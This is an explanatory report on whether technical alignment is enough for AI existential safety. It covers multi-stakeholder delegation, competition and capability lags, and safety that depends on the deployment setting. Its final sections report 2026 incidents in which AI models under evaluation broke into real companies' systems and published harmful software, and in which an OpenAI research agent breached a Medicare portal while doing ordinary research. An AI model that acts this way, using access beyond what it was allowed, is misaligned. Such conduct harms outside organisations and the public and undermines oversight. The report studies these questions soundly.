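# Is Technical Alignment Enough? Competition, Multiple Stakeholders and Deployment in AI Existential Safety

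## What is technical alignment, and what might it leave out?

Technical alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make an AI system act as its user, developer or some other principal intends. People often work on it because they fear that a very capable system will competently pursue ends that nobody chose. Existential safety is the larger goal of protecting humanity from extinction or from permanent loss of control over its future. Since about 2020, several AI researchers have argued that solving technical alignment would not by itself ensure existential safety. They think the outcome also depends on who deploys AI systems, for whose benefit and under what competitive pressure, and on how many systems interact. Other researchers accept most of this but doubt that it changes much about what to work on.

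The argument is hard to follow without fixed terms, because people on both sides use the word "alignment" for more than one thing.

### The basic terms

A principal is the person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to someone who may not do it properly. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) breaks delegating a task to an AI system into steps. The principal has to work out what she wants and convey it to the system, which then has to turn that goal into the right actions. Any of these steps can fail. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants software that screens résumés without racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The software uses names, addresses and schools as stand-ins for race and still makes biased choices. This is a failure of technical alignment because the software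 didn't do what the developer himself wanted.

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives the usual technical meaning of alignment as getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants, or to succeed in doing it. The first is called intent alignment and the second impact alignment. An assistant that books the wrong train because the railway's website listed the wrong time is aligned in intent but not in impact.

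A stakeholder is a person or institution that controls an AI system, has a claim to control it, or bears its effects. Stakeholders include all principals and many others. Deployment means putting a system to use, inside or outside a company, with particular tools, permissions, users and oversight. A system already in use can later become more capable or more dangerous, and Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, count such a change as a deployment event in its own right.

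They used "existential safety" to mean only avoiding human extinction. They chose extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. Later that year Critch widened the term to cover any risk from AI with a moral weight comparable to extinction. This report uses the wider sense, which includes a future in which people survive but can never again decide what happens to them. That sense is still much narrower than "AI safety", which also covers harms such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist.

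### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people give one or more AI systems responsibility for something they want done. They classify cases by the number of people and the number of AI systems, in that order.

- Single/single delegation has one human stakeholder and one AI system. A job applicant asks a chatbot to tidy up her cover letter.
- Single/multi delegation has one stakeholder and several systems. A shopkeeper uses one program to set prices and another to reorder stock. The first cuts a price, the second treats the rush of sales as lasting demand, and the storeroom fills with goods nobody will buy at full price.
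- Multi/single delegation has several stakeholders and one system. Forty households share a heating controller and do not agree on how warm a flat should be.
- Multi/multi delegation has several of each. Thousands of commuters follow their own navigation apps around a traffic jam. Each app finds its driver the quickest route, and together they fill a quiet residential street with cars.

A "single" stakeholder is an idealisation. An institution can count as one if it is organised well enough to be treated as one person for the system's purposes. Critch and Krueger concede that exactly when this holds is an open research question. A company whose directors have fallen out is a single stakeholder only in name. Counting stakeholders this way also leaves out people who delegate nothing to the system, such as the residents of that street, who still get the traffic.

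Most of the technical work that people cited in 2020 as relevant to catastrophic risk concerned one stakeholder and one AI system. Critch and Krueger find this focus understandable, because it is the simplest place to start and getting a machine to do what even one person wants is still hard in many domains. But they worry that powerful AI would not stay limited to one stakeholder and one system for long.

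### Three different claims

People who say that alignment is not enough may mean any of three things, and a good answer to one might not address the others.

They may mean that a safety method which works will go unused. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short conference talk, argued that safety is expensive and that existential safety is a common good, so a developer who pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit. His main example is keeping a human in the loop. An organisation may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system acting alone would need milliseconds. He also imagined a developer who stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. One such release carries a small risk, but many of them together carry a large one. Critch made a similar calculation. To be 55% sure that a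 million uses of some technology will all avoid catastrophe, one needs to be about 99.99994% sure of each use (0.9999994 to the power of a million is about 0.55). Individual developers have little reason to reduce risks that are already so small for each use.

Or they may mean that systems which each serve their own principal can do harm together, as the navigation apps did. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), the newest statement of this view, describes the problem as a failure to compose. Aligned systems can form a troublesome collective, and even an aligned collective can turn out badly once it meets institutions and changing incentives. Critch has made the same complaint about personal AI systems, arguing that giving everyone a powerful and loyal assistant would increase each person's agency and might only hasten whatever destructive outcome a society was already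 heading for. Krueger supports the point with a thought experiment in which everybody wakes up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. He expects that many people would immediately start exploiting weaknesses in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. This is an intuition, not evidence, and he allows that people might adapt their norms if the change came smoothly enough.

Finally, a system may serve the wrong principal. The clearest example is a chemistry assistant that obeys a poisoner. In a more ordinary example from Korinek and Balwit, the operator of a social network builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and leaves it running. The model does what its operator wants, but the polarisation is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the decision-makers. Choosing a different principal may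 only replace one danger with another. Krueger thinks that AI which obeys its developer leads to an extreme concentration of power, and that AI which obeys its users leads to something "a little bit like anarchy".

These problems call for different remedies. Making a safety method cheaper helps if developers were skipping it because it was too expensive, but it doesn't stop a dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly. Rules about who may operate powerful systems might stop the dictator but still leave the commuters stuck in their side street, since none of them meant any harm.

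The three claims also depend differently on what it means to "solve" alignment. If it means that somebody has discovered a working method, all three stand. If it means that every deployed system does what its principal intends, the worry about unused methods is ruled out by assumption, but the worries about interaction and bad principals remain. Arguments about whether alignment is sufficient make no progress when people use different definitions.

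### Aligned with the user, or with humanity?

A larger confusion is about whom the system is supposed to be aligned with. Korinek and Balwit use "direct alignment" to mean that a system's goals fit those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else, and "social alignment" to mean that its goals fit those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone affected. The biased résumé software lacks direct alignment, while the engagement model has direct alignment but lacks social alignment.

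Social alignment is much harder to define. In its ideal form, it needs a rule that ranks outcomes for society by combining the welfare of all its members. Korinek and Balwit say this is unattainable in practice, so they settle for a partial ordering, which covers only the comparisons on which a society can reach a judgement. They expect that meeting even this weaker standard will usually take laws, norms and other outside pressure, because the operator's interests conflict with the group's.

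Some influential definitions make good outcomes part of what alignment means. Yudkowsky, in *AI alignment*, a reference entry for the online community LessWrong, describes the field as the study of how to build advanced machine intelligences such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". This definition makes it hard to claim that alignment is not enough, whatever the evidence. Suppose people build and run aligned systems, and humanity dies out as a result. Running the systems did not produce a good outcome, so by this definition they were not aligned, and the case is not a counterexample.

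The definition almost rules out the claim, but it leaves two gaps. First, aligned systems might stay in a laboratory while somebody else runs unaligned ones. Second, each system might produce good outcomes when run alone but not alongside a million others, and it is unclear whether all of them or none of them would then count as unaligned.

Researchers who favour the narrow meaning do not always stick to it. Critch and Krueger define alignment in general as agreement with the values of some other entity, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. But they also discuss "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which humanity could not stop. They call such AI misaligned precisely when humans could not survive its deployment, which defines misalignment by outcomes rather than values. The word's meaning has not settled since. *'AI Alignment'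 Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a current usage in which a system counts as misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society.

Critch thinks the broad goal is important enough to deserve its own name, and he suggests "global alignment" or "civilizational alignment". From here on, "technical alignment" and "alignment" on its own both have the narrow meaning of methods that make an AI system act as its user, developer or other principal intends.

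The narrow meaning also has the drawback of making it too easy to show that alignment is not enough. A principal may want something terrible, as the example of the poisoner shows, so alignment in this sense cannot guarantee safety. To be worth arguing about, the claim has to be about how much of the danger to humanity would remain if alignment worked.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Critch wrote that about half his motivation for his 2020 survey of research areas was concern that progress in alignment, which usually focuses on one stakeholder and one system, is inadequate for existential safety. He still called that work a good first step. In a later comment, he put the largest share of his probability of existential failure, though not necessarily a majority, on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. The estimate is his own judgement, and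 he described no model behind it. Krueger reached a similar view by considering incentives, and said that humanity may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, goes further than either. His 2025 essay recasts AI safety as a "neverending institutional challenge". He argues that alignment could be sufficient only if no catastrophe arises from systemic effects and the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He thinks both conditions are highly uncertain. If powerful AI spreads, as earlier transformative technologies did, some of the people developing it will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. He compares AI to nuclear technology, where the "alignment" problem is close to solved: reactors reliably produce power and warheads reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. The danger of nuclear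 war persists for institutional reasons. The comparison shows that control over a technology does not bring peace among those who control it. It is less helpful for judging how much of AI risk is technical, because a warhead cannot pursue a goal against its owner's wishes, whereas an AI system might, which is why alignment research exists.

Casper also argues that better alignment can make matters worse by speeding up development and making misuse more effective. He would rather the field build governments' capacity, make AI companies more transparent and accountable, and prepare for disasters.

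Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that Casper was arguing against almost nobody, because alignment researchers rarely claim that solving the technical problem would be enough. He said that practically all the ones he could think of talk constantly about governance and competitive races. Casper answered that he was concerned more with what researchers do than with what they say they believe, and that large parts of the field act as though alignment were enough. Byrnes objected that this was circular if "the field" meant the people who work on alignment. He pointed to organisations that had moved money and staff towards governance, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had left technical alignment research altogether.

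Byrnes and Casper hardly differ on whether technical alignment is enough. Byrnes thinks that if anyone ever builds AI far beyond human ability, survival will require both adequate safety practices and some way to ensure that the relevant people follow them. He compares this to virus research, where some laboratories still handle potential pandemic viruses with weaker precautions than they should. He does not conclude that inventing the strictest class of containment laboratory was a waste of time. Casper agreed that such inventions are good to have, but complained that the leading AI companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness warrants.

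Critch's post drew a similar response in its comments. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wrote that he "totally" agreed that many important problems would remain even if people could align AI. He wanted to know which of the remaining risks were the biggest and what technical research could do about them. He suspected that most of the post's unusual views came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks are. Some others in these debates expect more capable AI to solve most of the remaining coordination problems.

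People disagree about where effort should go partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Casper thinks it more likely than not that existing alignment methods are good enough for safety, and if he is right, further work on them would add little safety. Byrnes expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder, and he thinks that AI far beyond human ability will probably cause human extinction. Someone who shares Byrnes's view can accept all the arguments about institutions and still choose to work on alignment.

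## Why would one user with one AI system become many users with many systems?

If there were only one well-meaning user and one powerful AI system, making the system do what she intends would remove much of the danger. Critch and Krueger argued that success with a single user and a single system would soon produce many users and many systems, which the original safety method was not designed for. They also listed ways people could end up deploying a deadly system, but did not try to show that this is likely. They wrote in 2020 that the AI systems of the day were too limited to pose such a risk, so their argument is about more powerful ones.

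### AI that nobody could stop

The central concept is prepotent AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. To qualify, the change must also be one that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if everyone suddenly agreed to try. Steering the change in another direction does not count as stopping it.

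The unanimity clause excludes many cases. Burning coal doesn't count as unstoppable under it, because people could stop next week if they all agreed to, however hard that is in practice. AI might likewise cause extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this possibility but set it aside, which is an awkward omission because many coordination failures take this form.

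Critch and Krueger name three abilities, any one of which might be enough to make an AI system prepotent, even if it were not good at everything. The system might outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers. It might copy itself and consume physical resources faster than people could respond, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by getting past its immune system. Or it might persuade nations to hand over control of their resources.

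For this reason they avoid the more familiar word "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI could be dangerous with only a few of those abilities. They also wanted an argument that didn't depend on AI behaving roughly like a rational agent, as they thought Bostrom's case for expecting a superintelligence to be unstoppable did. By "AI system" they mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whoever built them, so an economy of automated companies could be prepotent even if no single program in it were.

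Critch and Krueger's "human fragility argument" gives a reason to expect prepotent AI to harm people, though it might not. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation, while machines already operate under the ocean and on Mars. A large change that nobody can stop could push any of these conditions beyond what people can survive. Each way this could happen is unlikely, but there are many, so the chance that at least one happens is much higher. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system to an arbitrarily chosen planet, which would probably not support human life.

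The fragility argument applies only to a system chosen arbitrarily, with no effort to make it safe, and nobody would choose a system that way. Critch and Krueger say they cannot tell how much effort would be enough. They cite conflicting research on organisations. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually fail catastrophically, while studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that people can run hazardous systems for decades without incident. The fragility argument is a good reason to take care, but it doesn't show how likely careful developers are to fail.

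Critch and Krueger treat a system that becomes prepotent after its release as newly deployed, because humanity loses control from then on, just as it would if the system had been prepotent from the start. A system can become prepotent without any change to its software. For example, a war could destroy so much of humanity's capacity to cope that people can no longer survive a system that is already running. Its developers could miss this even if they tested the system perfectly on the day of release.

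### How a single system multiplies

Suppose somebody builds a powerful system that reliably does what one person wants. The multiplicity thesis holds that other people will probably soon have incentives to gain a share of control over the system, to replicate its capabilities, or both. Critch and Krueger describe four pathways.

- Outsiders seek control. A system that could reshape an economy will interest governments, investors and anyone else whom it could affect.
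- The creators disagree. Partners who never expected to succeed may not have settled what to do with the result, and higher stakes can split a team that used to act as one.
- The creators sell copies, because buyers will pay for them.
- Rivals replicate the system, because seeing that something works gives other research groups both a reason and some confidence to try.

Even with only one developer and one system, outside pressure and disagreements among the creators turn one stakeholder into several. Sales and replication then add more systems.

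Developers already sell AI routinely, although most of the leading ones sell access to a model and keep the model itself. OpenAI serves around a billion users this way, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Whether that counts as one system or a billion depends on the question. It makes sense to count one system if every copy has the same flaw, but two if two copies are negotiating a price for opposing customers. Critch and Krueger accept both ways of counting.

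The thesis predicts only incentives, and an owner can refuse to share a system however badly others want it. To conclude that there will be many users and many systems, one must also assume that owners will usually give in or that rivals will usually catch up.

### Five ways to deploy something deadly

Critch and Krueger then ask how anyone could make the mistake of deploying AI that humanity cannot survive. They sort the possibilities with a series of yes-or-no questions about the developers, so that every case falls under exactly one type.

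- Type 1a is uncoordinated development, in which no single team is mainly responsible. In their example, one group runs a system that manages machine-learning development online. Another group publishes an algorithm, the system makes use of it, and it thereby gains the one ability that it lacked to become prepotent.
- Type 1b is unrecognised prepotence. A single team built the system without realising that it was prepotent or would become so, and designed its safety measures for something weaker.
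- Type 1c is unrecognised misalignment. The team knew how powerful the system was but wrongly believed that people could survive its deployment.
- Type 1d is involuntary deployment. The team knew of the danger and did not mean to deploy the system, but somebody released it by accident, hackers or soldiers took it, or the system found its own way out. This type also includes a system already in use that later events make deadly.
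- Type 1e is voluntary deployment. The team knew and went ahead, perhaps from indifference to human survival, from a wish to threaten an enemy, or because somebody had won them over with a confused moral argument.

Technical alignment research most directly helps the team that misjudges its own system. It does little to stop people who knowingly deploy a deadly one. Critch and Krueger point out that a few misguided developers might still do this even if most of the field had found alignment easy. Preventing theft is mainly a matter of security. In the example of the two groups, each group's product could have worked as intended until the two interacted.

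Only uncoordinated development needs more than one developer, but the number of developers matters for the other types too, because each additional team capable of building such a system might misjudge it, lose it or misuse it.

Four social conditions make these mistakes more likely, and Critch and Krueger say there may be others. In an unsafe development race (type 2a), teams move resources from safety to speed, which could raise the risk of every type of deadly deployment. Economic displacement (2b) would leave most people with nothing to bargain with, because automated companies could sustain an economy without them. In human enfeeblement (2c), people become physically or mentally weaker by relying on AI and then mismanage dangerous technologies they inherited. In impaired discussion (2d), people stop talking sensibly about the risk. False alarms might have discredited the subject, political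 parties might have made it a sign of party loyalty, or researchers might be afraid of spreading dangerous information.

None of these four conditions requires an AI system to disobey anyone. This part of the scheme most strongly supports the view that alignment is not enough, but it is also the least precise. Critch and Krueger draw arrows from the social conditions to the deployment mistakes but put no numbers on them, so the scheme can't show how much of the total risk comes from society and how much from faulty systems.

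### Would people coordinate in time?

Many powerful AI systems might still be manageable with ordinary diplomacy and institutions. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which people whose AI systems obey them would find non-technical ways to avoid building prepotent AI, or to keep it safe if they built it. They give two examples. The first is the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed it in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. The second is the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose members agreed on the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy.

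The internet is the less reassuring example because anyone who wants to reach other computers gains by using the same protocol as everyone else, whereas a developer who breaks a safety agreement may gain an advantage over those who keep it. The ozone treaty is a better comparison because it made companies give up products they were selling, but 14 years is a very long time in AI.

Critch and Krueger support the pessimistic view with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing investors' use of automated trading systems. They also cite the First World War, in which commanders used machine guns and mustard gas but had not adapted their tactics to them, and casualties were unprecedented. They then give an earlier version of Krueger's thought experiment about people suddenly becoming smarter, in which the dangers include faster pollution and violent attempts to seize power.

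These examples are relevant because machine guns did what soldiers wanted and the trading systems were ordinary commercial tools. But neither event came close to ending humanity, and a few selected successes and failures can't show how often coordination fails.

Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view is right. They offer a third, precautionary view, which they acknowledge is a value judgement. They think it is wise to work out in technical detail what many users with many AI systems would require, and to do so before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. An optimist could agree, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The advice is less attractive to someone who thinks one developer will win outright, or that AI will change so much that early research will be useless.

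### What if one developer pulled far ahead?

A developer with a decisive lead would have no rivals able to copy its system, but it would still have outsiders demanding a say, partners who might fall out, and customers willing to pay. The thesis fails completely only if, before anyone catches up, the leader stays united, keeps the system to itself and becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else, including its own government. The outcome therefore depends on how long a lead lasts compared with the time needed to turn it into that kind of power. Researchers can measure how long leads last, at least for released models.

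The research group Epoch AI ranks AI models with its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead in turn up to June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some of these leads lasted longer. The index also ranks models rather than companies, so a company's new model can replace its old one at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it and led for another 98, which kept the company in front for more than six months.

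Several developers are close to the top. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026), an AI institute, placed six companies in the top tier of a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. By the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. The ranking measures users' preferences, and two models that users like equally may differ greatly in how much damage they could do.

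No company dominates computing power among the leading developers either. Epoch AI measured the capacity of five of them at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI therefore had about 28% of the five developers' total, but the uncertainty is large enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead. Most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI, so newcomers could in principle buy or rent some of it.

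### How fast capabilities spread

Open-weight models give the clearest evidence of replication. Their developers publish the models' numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model on each day matched, on average, the best model of any kind from four months earlier. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

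That estimate of the lag is generous to open models. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scores. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag becomes six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. And some closed developers keep their best models unreleased.

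Hacking ability is more relevant to catastrophe than a general score, and open models lag a little further behind closed ones on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. It found the model's hacking ability comparable to that of a closed model from February and its overall ability comparable to that of one from December. CAISI also found that the strongest closed American models were still significantly better at hacking.

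| Comparison | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 only (CAISI) | about 4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows why single test results can mislead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that it beat two leading American models on a test of finding known security flaws. But on a broader measure of hacking in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was six to seven months behind the best closed models. It was still good enough to be dangerous, since Epoch AI's researchers found that it could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working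 attacks for about $1,000 each.

Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. Rivals who replicate a capability can limit access to it at first, so public release can come after replication.

All these lags are between models that outsiders can test, so they might not reveal a decisive lead inside a company. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in a newsletter about AI models, judges it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models internally than their Chinese competitors do. It argues that American companies spend months testing a model before release while the Chinese companies use that time to catch up, which makes the public gap smaller than the real one. A fixed lag in months also becomes a larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. If AI began to improve itself quickly, four months could be enough for the leader to get out of reach. The record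 since 2023 makes a decisive lead look unlikely under the conditions of those years, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if progress sped up that much.

The thesis might also fail if a state gained a monopoly. A government that took over every leading developer on its territory could forbid sales and end domestic competition. The United States is the obvious candidate, since Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from there and estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. But a government is rarely a single stakeholder. Its ministries and armed forces want different things, and the other party can gain control of the system by winning an election. A dictator whom everyone obeys would be closer to a single stakeholder.

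Even a united government would face other governments with strong reasons to build the same thing. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. China's six leading AI firms have stayed this close while earning only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. An American monopoly would have to hold back these Chinese firms as well. It also couldn't remove the open-weight models already in circulation because, as AISI notes, nobody can withdraw a model once other people have copies.

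## How does the setting of deployment change whether a model is safe?

People who have a copy of a model decide what to connect it to. One person might use it to correct her spelling, while another might give it the passwords to his company's servers. The same model could do far more damage in the second case. Some researchers therefore argue that nobody can call a model safe without saying where and how people will use it.

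The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into opening something harmful. A phishing email might say that a project is due and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the criminal doesn't have to show to the model that writes the email. To be sure of never helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary work emails too.

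The criminal in this example hasn't bypassed any safety training, so better training wouldn't stop him. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attacks arrive, as email scanners are. They also think it is easier to catch misuse afterwards than to judge each request on arrival, because a company that hosts a model can look at hundreds of requests from the same account. That doesn't help when someone runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

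The title of their essay overstates their argument, which is mainly about misuse and, they say, applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and want models to refuse to produce it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, agrees with much of it but objects to blanket statements. Some safeguards work best in the model and others in the product or the place of use, and people have to work out where each one works best.

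The argument also depends on the model not knowing what its work is for, which is usual when a model only answers questions. But an agent that creates both the email and the attachment can see both, unless the criminal splits the job between two accounts. Agents therefore often have more of the information they need to refuse, though they can also do more harm directly.

### Testing more than the model

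Safety engineers in other industries already assess machines in the conditions where they are used. For a self-driving car, these include road layout, speed limit and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. They contrast it with the "upstream" work typical of frontier AI, which focuses on what a model could do regardless of application, such as evade human control.

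*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for testing safety in three layers, which it illustrates with misinformation. Tests of capability measure how often a system produces false statements. Tests of human interaction measure whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading and whether the product clearly labels AI-generated content. The third layer covers effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the media, which depend partly on whether a country has fact-checkers and sources that people trust.

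Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations available in October 2023 and found that most tested only capability. They called this the "context gap". It exists partly because a laboratory can test a model's answers in an afternoon, while some effects on people appear only after months of use and some effects on society may remain unknown until after release. If a regulator demanded complete results from all three layers before release, nobody could provide them.

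### One model in three settings

Suppose a company that sells medical gloves uses the same model in three ways.

At first the model is a chatbot without tools. An employee asks it about import rules and it gives her a wrong answer. Nothing happens until she acts on the answer, so she has a chance to check it. A dishonest employee could also use it to write convincing fake invoices.

Then the company makes the model a coding agent and gives it the credentials for its ordering system. A mistake can now take effect before anyone reads it. The agent could delete the customer list or expose it to outsiders. The model's developer has no way of knowing that the company never backed up that list, but the company knows, and it can have the agent work on a copy and require a person's approval for anything irreversible.

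Finally, the company lets the agent use the open internet to compare suppliers' prices. The agent can now harm strangers, for example by breaking into a supplier's website to find a price list. The supplier never agreed to this, can't limit the agent's permissions, and may not know that the agent exists.

Each setting therefore needs safeguards that the one before it did not. Contracts and laws could share out the work in several ways, but this is a reasonable one:

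| Who | Chat without tools | Coding agent with company credentials | Agent with open internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, and watch accounts for misuse | Train it to ask before irreversible steps | Train it to leave other people's systems alone, and block attacks automatically |
| Evaluator | Test the answers and whether people rely on them too much | Test the agent on a replica of a company's systems | Check what the test can reach, and watch it live |
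| Deploying firm | Tell staff what they may use it for | Limit credentials, keep backups and require approvals | Limit the sites it can reach, and stop it if it strays |
| User | Check answers before relying on them | Review the changes it makes | Say what is off limits |
| Regulator | Set standards for reporting misuse | Enforce the protection of customers' data | Require prompt warnings to outsiders |

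Testing a model before release is a form of deployment, and it can be unusually dangerous. Developers often turn off some of their safeguards for these tests to find out what the model could do without them. Isolating the test environment then has to make up for the missing safeguards, and an outside contractor may be responsible for that isolation.

### Tests that reached real companies

This arrangement failed in 2026 at Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that investors had valued it at $450 million in 2025. Several leading AI developers used Irregular to test how well their models could hack. In these tests, a model has to find secret information hidden in a fictional company's network.

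Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines did have access, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew.

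The most serious case involved four of the six runs. Irregular had given its fictional company a name that also belonged to a real website. When Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real website and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public online library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the last case, an internal research model looked through roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application.

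The other developers' announcements came one at a time. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that its models had also exploited a real website with the fictional company's name. A day later, Meta said one of its models had broken into an outside service (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all the developers involved in late July.

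Constantin points out that these events trace back to one shared contractor's faulty test environment, so they are mostly evidence about how companies manage a supplier. The four announcements should not count as four independent failures. If four companies had separately lost control of four models, that would be alarming evidence about the models.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* goes further and traces the issue to a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes three scenarios, only one of which involved the unlucky name. The common factor in all three was internet access.

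The companies also differ over who was responsible. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would make its changes as if it alone were responsible. Irregular admitted that it had failed to spot the real website and promised to agree more clearly with its customers on how each test is set up.

Irregular also explained why its staff missed the problem. They usually had two or three days for a set of tests. Ordinary monitoring tools were little help because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. These difficulties don't explain why nobody checked beforehand whether the machines could reach the internet, and Anthropic accepts that such a check would have helped.

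Outsiders were less forgiving. A security executive told The Record that Irregular's account was "full of excuses". A professor objected to how prominently Irregular stated that it had no evidence of a breach at any customer. Irregular's customers are the AI developers, so that statement did not cover the victims, which were other companies.

The clearest support for the view that safety depends on the setting comes from the safeguards Anthropic had removed. The models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions. Anthropic says those protections would have blocked what the models did. If so, the same models would not have harmed these organisations with the public safeguards in place. However, this is Anthropic's own judgement, and the company has an obvious interest in its public products looking safe.

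### The Medicare portal

The models in Irregular's tests had been told to hack something, but in Australia an OpenAI agent broke into a government system while doing ordinary research. OpenAI had asked it, as part of an internal test, to find information about medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), after failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that this agent, too, lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

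OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI reported it to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an address where the public can report security problems. The agency's staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Both OpenAI and the government were therefore slow, although most of the twelve weeks between the breach and the email had passed before OpenAI knew about the breach.

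Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also said staff had considered the matter technical and so had written to technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

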